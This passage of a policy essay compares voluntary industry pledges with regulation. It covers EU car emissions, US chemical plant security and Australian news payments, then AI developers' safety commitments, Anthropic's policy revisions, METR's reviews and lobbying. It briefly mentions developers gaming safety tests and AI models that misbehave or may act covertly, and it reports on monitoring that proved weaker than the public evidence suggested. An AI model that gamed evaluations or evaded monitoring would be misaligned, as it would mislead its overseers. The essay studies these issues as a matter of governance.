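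European makers passed the interim range early, reaching about 163 g/km in 2003, and then progress slowed. A Commission source told Just Auto's *Belgium* well before the deadline that they would end up at 145–148 g/km. The source said that this was common knowledge inside the Commission but "politically incorrect to say". Even that forecast was too optimistic. New cars sold in the EU averaged about 154 g/km in 2008, which means that the industry delivered about 32 of the promised 46 grams. Fiat's cars averaged a little under 140 and Daimler's around 175. (Daimler sold much heavier cars, so this isn't a pure measure of effort.)

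The Commission did carry out its threat. The campaign group Transport & Environment says in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the failure was already clear by 2006 and inspired the binding targets. In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the EU wouldn't reach its own goal of 120 g/km by 2012 without further measures, as the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) records. The regulation followed in April 2009 and aimed for a fleet average of 130 g/km by 2012, according to the European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009). The European Commission (2009) then stopped monitoring the associations' progress on the grounds that the regulation had superseded their commitments.

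The regulation gave each manufacturer its own limit, based on the average weight M of its cars in kilograms:

limit = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

A company whose cars averaged 400 kg more than the reference weight therefore had a limit about 18 g/km higher. Until 2018 a company that exceeded its limit owed €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by four grams would have owed €140 million. The limits applied to 65% of each company's cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015.

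Official emissions fell to about 120 g/km by 2015, a drop of 34 g/km in seven years, compared with 32 g/km in the previous thirteen. Part of the drop began before the regulation took effect. Transport & Environment reports that carmakers launched ranges of fuel-saving models in 2008, partly in reaction to the impending law, although record oil prices and new car taxes also encouraged them. An impending law seems to have influenced carmakers more than the distant prospect of one had ten years earlier.

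However, much of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road emitted under 10% more than their official figures in 2001 but around 40% more by 2015. Carmakers had become better at the test, and regulators who use safety tests to judge AI models should expect developers to do the same. A binding rule would give developers more reason to do it.

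The carmakers also gained time. The regulation came eleven years after the promise, and another six years passed before the limits applied to every car. This record fits well with Glachant's warning that companies may sign agreements to postpone a law, though it doesn't prove that ACEA signed in bad faith.

### American chemical plants

The attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention to chemical plants as possible targets. That October Senator Jon Corzine introduced a bill that would have made plants improve their security and consider safer chemicals and processes, under EPA supervision. In 2002 the industry's main trade association, the American Chemistry Council, adopted a mandatory security code for its members as part of Responsible Care, the programme whose members had been slower than other companies to reduce pollution. The council says that it acted "without waiting for government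 direction". No rule existed yet, but Corzine's bill had been before Congress for months.

Members had to assess how vulnerable each plant was and then fix the weaknesses. According to MHL News' *Safety in chemical industry's numbers*, the association's president told the Department of Homeland Security that all 140 member companies had completed their assessments and, by the end of 2003, had improved security at their highest-priority plants. This looks far better than the programme's record on pollution, but the association was reporting on its own members. The code required outsiders, such as local police or fire officers, to confirm that a plant had made its planned improvements, but it didn't require anyone independent to judge whether the plan was good. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2003 that no agency was monitoring what plants had done.

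The code also covered only the association's members, who ran about 1,000 sites. The GAO put that at 7% of the sites that had to file risk management plans because they held large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Many of the others were water treatment works or farm suppliers rather than chemical manufacturers, and some other trade associations had their own security initiatives, so the 7% figure doesn't show how much of the danger went unaddressed. Still, the association could do nothing about a careless company that wasn't a member.

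In March 2003 it urged Congress to create a national programme requiring all chemical facilities to assess and address their vulnerabilities. The holdout argument predicts this, since the members had already paid for their own assessments.

But the association was choosing between two laws. A Senate committee had approved Corzine's bill unanimously in July 2002, but the industry lobbied against it and the full Senate never voted on it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Chemical industry endorses government plant security reports* (2003) says that the association sided with Republican leaders, whose drafts gave oversight to Homeland Security instead of the EPA. Like DuPont on the ozone layer, the association supported regulation when a version it liked less was also possible.

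Congress finally gave Homeland Security the power to regulate security at chemical plants in October 2006, and the department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. The American Chemistry Council's *Chemical Security Safeguarding Facilities* lists them among the programmes that apply to its industry. Plants had to report holding more than a set amount of certain chemicals. Those the department considered high-risk had to assess their vulnerabilities and write a security plan. The department would review the plan and inspect the plant, and it could fine a plant up to $25,000 a day or order it to close.

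The law suited the association's members. Homeland Security could not reject a security plan for lacking a particular measure, so it couldn't insist on safer chemicals. The department could also accept a security programme designed by a private body in place of the standard plan, which let members reuse their existing work. The law also covered many companies outside the association, though Congress exempted some sites, including public water systems.

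But the law had an expiry date, so Congress had to keep renewing it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for another extension. One senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme, which covered more than 3,200 high-risk sites, lapsed on 28 July. Homeland Security could still advise those sites, but could no longer inspect them or require a plan. The industry had wanted the programme to continue. Support from leading firms had helped the law pass, but it was not enough to keep the law in force.

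### News in Australia

Australia passed its News Media Bargaining Code in 2021 to make large platforms pay publishers for news. The code applied only to platforms that the Treasurer designated, which then had to bargain with publishers. If the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers. CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes such laws, notes in *The Harms of Mandatory Online News Payments Explainer* (2026) that the Treasurer could decline to designate a platform that made voluntary deals. Designation was a stronger threat than the FTC's or the Commission's because it didn't require another vote.

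Before the code passed, Google said the law would "break" its search service, and Facebook briefly blocked news in Australia. Both companies then negotiated with publishers, from which The Intercept (2022) concluded that the industry had backed down. The government had also compromised by amending the bill to require the Treasurer to consider voluntary deals. The deals were worth A$200–250 million a year, according to Bucy (2026), and the government never designated a platform.

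In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would not renew its deals. The threat failed even though the Treasurer could still have designated Meta, because Meta could then have removed news from its platforms, as it had done in Canada in 2023, and owed publishers nothing. The cost R of the threatened rule could therefore never be higher for Meta than the cost of dropping news, which Meta evidently considered small.

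The government announced a replacement in December 2024. The plan appeared to stall when the Trump administration threatened tariffs on Australian goods, according to UTS (2026), and PIJI complained in *Stalling tactics and costly tantrums* in June 2025 that nothing had happened. In April 2026 the White House called the plan "foreign extortion", as Capital Brief's *Labor dismisses Meta’s news incentive gripe as more Trump tariffs loom* reported. Parliament passed it anyway on 20 August 2026. It came into force on 27 August, according to the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*.

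The new law charges large social media and search services 2.75% of their Australian digital advertising revenue, and lets them reduce the charge by paying publishers. It covers Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, stresses that it applies whether or not they carry news. They can therefore no longer avoid the charge by removing news. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* describes this as closing a loophole in the code.

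According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), each dollar a platform pays to a large publisher reduces its charge by $1.50, and each dollar it pays to a small or medium-sized publisher reduces it by $2. A platform must have new deals with at least eight news groups to get any reduction, and no single group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.

A platform with A$1 billion in relevant revenue owes A$27.5 million if it refuses to deal with publishers. If it makes enough deals, it can cancel the whole charge by paying large publishers about A$18.3 million, or A$13.75 million if it deals only with smaller ones. With only seven deals, it would still owe the full A$27.5 million on top of what it had paid the publishers.

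The rates matter because a law has to be tougher on holdouts than on companies that comply. Under the original proposal, each dollar a platform spent on deals would have taken only a dollar off the charge, according to CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). The platform would have paid the same either way, and might well have preferred paying the government to negotiating with many publishers. The final version makes refusing about 50% more expensive than making deals with large publishers.

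Maguire (2026) reports that the law will require the platforms to pay more than A$300 million a year. If the platforms offset all of that through large publishers, they would spend about A$200 million, roughly what the old deals brought in. So the law may do little more than restore the payments Australia had before Meta left, with the cost shared by two more companies.

It is too early to tell whether the new law will work. Nobody seems to have announced a deal under it yet, and *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* (Gao, 2026) describes calls in the United States for retaliation. The law mostly leaves out AI companies. It doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots that answer without searching the internet, although Australian media companies had asked the government to consider including generative AI.

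### Comparing the four

| | Did the threat last? | Could outsiders check conduct? | Did a law reach the holdouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertising | It faded in 2001 and returned in 2007 | Barely | No |
| European cars | Yes, until the 2009 regulation | Yes, but only in laboratory tests | Nobody refused to sign; the law later bound each company |
| Chemical plants | Yes, until the 2007 rules | Not reliably before 2007 | Many of them, until 2023 |
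| Australian news | Yes, but Meta could avoid the code | They could see who had deals, but rarely the terms | Yes, from 2026 |

The carmakers are the strongest evidence that a lasting threat and good measurements are not enough, because they faced both and still broke their promise. No company had its own limit, and the deadline was too far away to affect the cars they were designing. A government that threatens AI developers as a group, with a deadline many years away, would repeat the part of the European approach that failed.

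Governments were also slow to act after a promise had failed. The EU took about three years to pass its regulation after the failure became obvious, and Australia took more than two years to replace the code after Meta's announcement. While a carmaker sells much the same cars over such a period, an AI developer that skipped its safety tests could release several new generations of models before any law passed, and by then the law might address the wrong dangers.

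The chemical industry shows that leading firms can regulate themselves without preventing a law that covers the holdouts. It is weaker evidence that their conduct made the law easier to pass, because the September 11 attacks were reason enough to regulate, and Congress still took more than three years to act after the association asked for a national programme.

The code left out 93% of the sites, which probably helped, since nobody could claim that the industry had already solved the problem. In AI, by contrast, most of the leading developers have signed at least one commitment, so a legislator who counts signatures may conclude, as Pitofsky did in 1999, that a law can wait. Advocates of regulation would do better to count the companies whose testing somebody has checked.

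A government also needs some hold over a company that would rather leave than comply. A chemical plant can't easily move, and no large carmaker would abandon Europe, but Meta could give up news in Australia at little cost. An AI developer could similarly keep a new model out of a small country that regulated it, but keeping it out of the EU or California would be much harder.

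## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The European carmakers' broken promise was easy to prove because a laboratory test produced a figure for every car. AI safety has no such figure, so researchers checking whether AI companies have kept their word rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves, though a few outsiders have also seen confidential evidence. Researchers have found few clear breaches. More often, a company has published too little for anyone to tell, or has changed a promise before it became burdensome to keep.

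### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the three indicators for red-teaming were whether the company tested its models internally, whether outsiders tested them, and whether the tests covered all the risks named in the text.

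A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and news reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

| Signed | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
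| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The average score was 53%. Wang and colleagues gave the July 2023 group an average of 69% and the September group about 45%, but signing early probably didn't cause the gap. Six of the seven early signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, and it scored no better than the weakest companies in the September group. The high scorers are large companies with frontier models, so they have more safety work to describe and more staff to describe it.

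Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half of the sixteen companies made no models that generate audio or images and automatically got full points. The other half averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero and none met all three indicators. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average 17%.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because companies have good reason to advertise such rewards.

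Companies tended to do the easier parts of each promise. All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only seven received credit for belonging to one that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps market them, but only the same two showed that their red-teaming had covered every listed risk.

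A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues also scored each company's flagship model, which the July 2023 promises didn't necessarily cover.

A high score doesn't prove much either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. We also can't tell from the scores whether signing changed anything. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before the White House asked for red-teaming, so it would have earned that point without the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they have done, partly so that outsiders can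 judge what the companies would have done anyway.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last days before it. xAI produced only a draft, which it said it would update within three months, but the final version did not appear until August.

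All twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 were Seoul signatories. The other eight signatories were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some had published more general statements about safety, and Mistral has since had to write a framework as a signatory of the EU code. But the signatories had made a simple promise to publish a framework by a given date, and eight of the twenty don't seem to have kept it, with no obvious consequences.

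A company can publish a framework that is weak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, graded eight developers in the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or lower. The grades depend on what the institute's reviewers think companies should do, which is often more than the companies have promised.

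Arguments about whether a company has broken its commitments tend to be about which models the commitments cover. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had called the release experimental. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both explanations might be reasonable, but the companies themselves decided which models counted.

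### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The best-known promise was in Anthropic's framework, which described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original version as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

The policy worked through AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the next level in place before going further. Anthropic put the third level in place in May 2025. That level included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and better security for model weights. The policy left the higher levels largely undefined.

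Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times. The first version let it relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the October 2024 version broadened this to any case where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May, the month it activated the third level, it decided that security at that level need not stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of users tricking a model, and that the few employees who might steal it added little to that danger.

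In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the clause about rivals applies | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by the most capable states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must argue in writing that the risk is acceptable | No threshold until AI could double the pace of AI progress |
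| Plans for future safeguards | Mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals that don't bind the company |
| Reporting on risk | Mainly model by model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

The new policy also no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post that accompanied the policy. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. The second was an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which the US government had done little about AI safety. The third was that one company might not be able to meet the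 higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself puts more weight on rivals. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the free-rider problem from the example of the six developers, and Anthropic responds by making its strictest promises conditional. If the company has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that *all* its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches them.

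Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and one is careless. Suppose Anthropic has five close rivals, and each has a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all five have them is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each has a 70% chance, it falls to 17%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival. So a single holdout can release Anthropic from its promise to delay. This gives advocates of binding rules a new argument, because a law that forced the last holdout to adopt strong safeguards could bring Anthropic's promise back into force.

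### Was it a breach?

Anthropic says that it hadn't yet faced the situation in which it would have had to pause. It had always said that the policy would change. By that account, it withdrew the promise without breaking it, and it did so in public. But for anyone who was relying on the promise, there is little difference between withdrawing it and breaking it. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected that time to come.

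Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came round to it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down the risks it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was the best option. They also accepted that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

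But they thought that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Governments and the public can hardly miss a company stopping work, whereas a long report concluding that the risks are high but worth taking may go unread. They also worried that rivals would copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. And they wrote that if Anthropic really believed that only collective action would work, it should be lobbying harder for regulation.

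AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He gave the company credit for saying so, since breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. About two months earlier, Anthropic had praised California's new law for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their commitments.

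The argument continued in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's complaints included the new policy and a separate, weaker framework that Anthropic had written to comply with the law. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost, such as strict filters on biology and support for California's SB 53.

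A company's conduct can differ from its promises. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which AI models misbehaved. By then Anthropic had no general promise to pause. Its slowdown is good news about its conduct, but a company that has not promised to slow down can also decide not to.

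Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. In version 3.4, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its conditional promises don't cover, but no outsider could show that it had failed to consider a pause. Other changes gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, more power over outside reviews. Version 3.4 also narrowed the group that must receive completely unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 of them.

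The same version narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. The company gave a sensible reason, that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it changed the definition just as its models were getting close to the threshold.

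Other developers had already made their promises depend on what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI said in its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly, and not to make one that would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Anthropic went further by no longer starting from an unconditional promise, but its reasoning was much like theirs.

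### What METR could verify

Some of Anthropic's new promises are easy to check. It published its first risk report with the new policy in February 2026 and the second in mid-August, within the six-month limit. Checking whether the reports are right is much harder. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rests partly on the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the expected harm from their known misalignment (behaviour that departs from what their developers intend) is low.

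METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) examined a section of the February report, which concluded that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they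 thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR's conclusions didn't change during the publication process. But Anthropic's willingness to allow this critical review is weak evidence that it would allow a more damaging one.

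METR had much better access for a larger study that it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't easily check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could at least disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

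*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. It said that a figure above two was plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have told readers more, and only someone with access to the private report could have pointed this out.

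A company may break a promise it means to keep without noticing. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had missed and then disclosed. Classifiers are among the main safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had promised to maintain. This looks like the clearest lapse in the record. It became public because Anthropic reported it, so a company that publishes less could have had a worse lapse without anyone knowing.

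Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A financial auditor would have to avoid such ties. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it can judge the company independently, but it can't make Anthropic act on its judgements.

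Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. If she is right, giving investigators better access won't be enough to enforce the companies' current promises.

### Free riding, cost or vague wording?

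Vague wording explains a lot of the companies' record. When Wang and colleagues' two scorers applied the same 30 indicators to the same companies, they disagreed in 117 of 480 cases, although they had nothing to gain from either answer. A company deciding whether it has kept its own promise has the same room for interpretation and a strong interest in the result. But vagueness can't explain why eight signatories seem to have missed the Seoul deadline, which was clear.

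The cost explanation fits more of the evidence. Companies join forums, describe their products and publish documents, but they do less of what is expensive or commercially awkward. Anthropic likewise adopted its third safety level, which it says it could do at reasonable cost, and withdrew its promises about the higher ones. Companies' scores for protecting model weights are a poor test of the cost explanation, because secrecy could account for them equally well.

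Free riding is a narrower explanation. A free rider, unlike a company that finds the work too expensive, would do it if that made everyone else do it too. Anthropic says that rivals are its main reason, and its conditional promises can help test this. If its competitors all adopted strong safeguards and Anthropic still didn't match them, cost would be the better explanation. That hasn't happened yet. Part of Anthropic's case isn't about free riding, because some security is beyond what any company can achieve alone, even if every rival were trying. We also can't tell from the record so far whether government threats affected any of this.

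Whether the same companies stay ahead also matters for the holdout argument. The top companies have mostly stayed the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led both the White House scores and the *AI Safety Index*. The two assessments used different methods, although both reward companies for publishing.

The holdouts are harder to identify. Meta refused the EU code, but it tied with Amazon on the White House promises. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a risk assessment that METR ran with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI was late with its framework and signed only one chapter of the EU code. Yet *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Meta and xAI both joined the White House accord of September 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six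 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is too new for anyone to have assessed compliance.

A company can therefore be a leader on one promise and a holdout on another, and a law that named the holdouts would soon be out of date. A safer law would define holdouts by their conduct, such as releasing a model without running a specified test. That would also cover a leader that changed its mind, as Anthropic did about pausing.

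## Have government threats changed what AI companies do?

The record of kept and broken promises doesn't show whether governments influenced the companies. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison, so most of the evidence comes from timing. If companies act because they fear a law, they should do more when a threat appears and less when it fades. The threat of American federal rules grew in 2023, vanished in January 2025 and partly returned in 2026. British and Californian politicians also made threats.

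For each episode we need to know what the government threatened, whether companies had reason to believe it, what they did next, and whether they would have done it anyway.

### The White House talks of 2023

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. She told them they were responsible for making their products safe, and said afterwards that the administration was prepared to support new regulations and laws. Eleven weeks later, seven companies signed the White House commitments.

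Companies had reason to believe only part of this threat. Congress was divided and had no major AI safety bill close to passing, but President Biden could issue an executive order by himself, and did that October. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence. It required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and to share the results of their red-teaming.

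The White House had announced the order together with the commitments, and signing them didn't spare the companies from it. Keeping the promises would therefore have done little to change the chance of new rules, and the incentive in the earlier inequality depends on that change. The companies could at most have gained some influence over what the order required by cooperating.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies that had kept their commitments for fear of federal rules now had less reason to do so. Yet Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first safety frameworks within about three weeks, in time for the Paris summit. A threat from Washington doesn't explain why they did, but they may have been thinking of Europe, where the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to start that August.

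Companies' requests to government seem to have followed American politics more closely. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged senators to create an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, under a president opposed to regulation, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind for other reasons, such as stronger competition from China.

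### Britain's promise to legislate

British ministers have promised several times to make AI companies' voluntary commitments binding, but still haven't. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several developers agreed to let governments test their new models before release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he wouldn't rush to regulate. Labour, then in opposition, said it would make the testing a legal duty, and its June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

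After Labour won the election, that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans, mentioned such legislation but named no bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come within the next year. Early in 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to align with the Trump administration. In late 2026 the government was still announcing voluntary pledges, including the Dumfries House Principles.

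Halfteck distinguishes between trying to legislate and succeeding. Labour had a majority of more than 170 seats, so it could almost certainly have passed a bill, but companies had less and less reason to think it would try. If they thought there was a 10% chance of ministers trying, they should have put the chance of a law at 10% at most, however large the majority.

The threat would have been weak even if companies had believed it. Ministers were proposing to require only what the companies had already promised, so a company that broke its promises would just have had to keep them later.

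Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access to models promised at Bletchley. Access then improved. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and OpenAI did the same with o1 later that year.

Labour's promise could have contributed, since the improvement came as the party was about to take power. But companies continued to give the institute access in 2025, after the bill had stalled. The institute's skilled testers find flaws at no charge to the companies, which is a good reason to cooperate whether or not a law is coming.

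### California's vetoed bill

California came much closer to passing a law. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut its model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable disasters, and it would have let California's attorney general sue those that broke its rules.

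Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August, so companies had good reason to take it seriously. They responded mainly by lobbying. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them, including narrower powers to sue before any harm occurred. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

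Lobbying was the obvious response because the bill would have covered every large developer, however carefully it behaved. More testing might have helped Wiener, who argued that the bill mostly asked companies to do what they had already promised. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all promised at Seoul that May to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They then opposed the bill, which would have given an attorney general some power over the same question.

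Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies mostly on disclosure.

It's hard to find any safety work that companies began because of SB 1047 or abandoned after the veto. One possible example is a revision to Anthropic's framework that loosened the clause about reckless rivals and took effect about two weeks after the veto. But a revision like that probably takes months, and Anthropic had supported the amended bill, so the timing is weak evidence that the veto prompted it.

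### The fight over federal preemption

Companies that oppose US state laws on AI can also seek federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Preemption would remove the threat of regulation by state legislatures, the only American legislatures that have carried out such a threat against frontier developers.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill later that year. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to consider withholding some broadband funding from states whose laws they thought too burdensome. The White House (2026) has also proposed a National Policy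 Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress hasn't enacted.

These threats targeted states and didn't work very well. Newsom signed SB 53 a few months after the Senate vote, and New York's governor signed a law on frontier models within days of Trump's December order.

Meanwhile the AI industry put a lot of money into politics. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Glachant's model and the drug companies' donations in the 1990s both suggest that firms will lobby when it costs them less than changing their conduct, and some of the AI industry's spending fits that pattern. An exception is the $20 million that Anthropic later gave to an opposing group to make regulation more likely.

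State laws seem to have changed what OpenAI asks for. On 2 June 2026, the day after Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint proposes what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", a federal law that adopts the substance of recent and pending state laws. Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had their own draft bill, the Great American AI Act.

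OpenAI had already called for federal rules two years earlier, when it opposed SB 1047. But now it was offering to accept nationally some of what the states had required. A company facing several state laws has a reason to do this, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. The offer is a change in OpenAI's political position, but it doesn't show that the company tests its models any more carefully.

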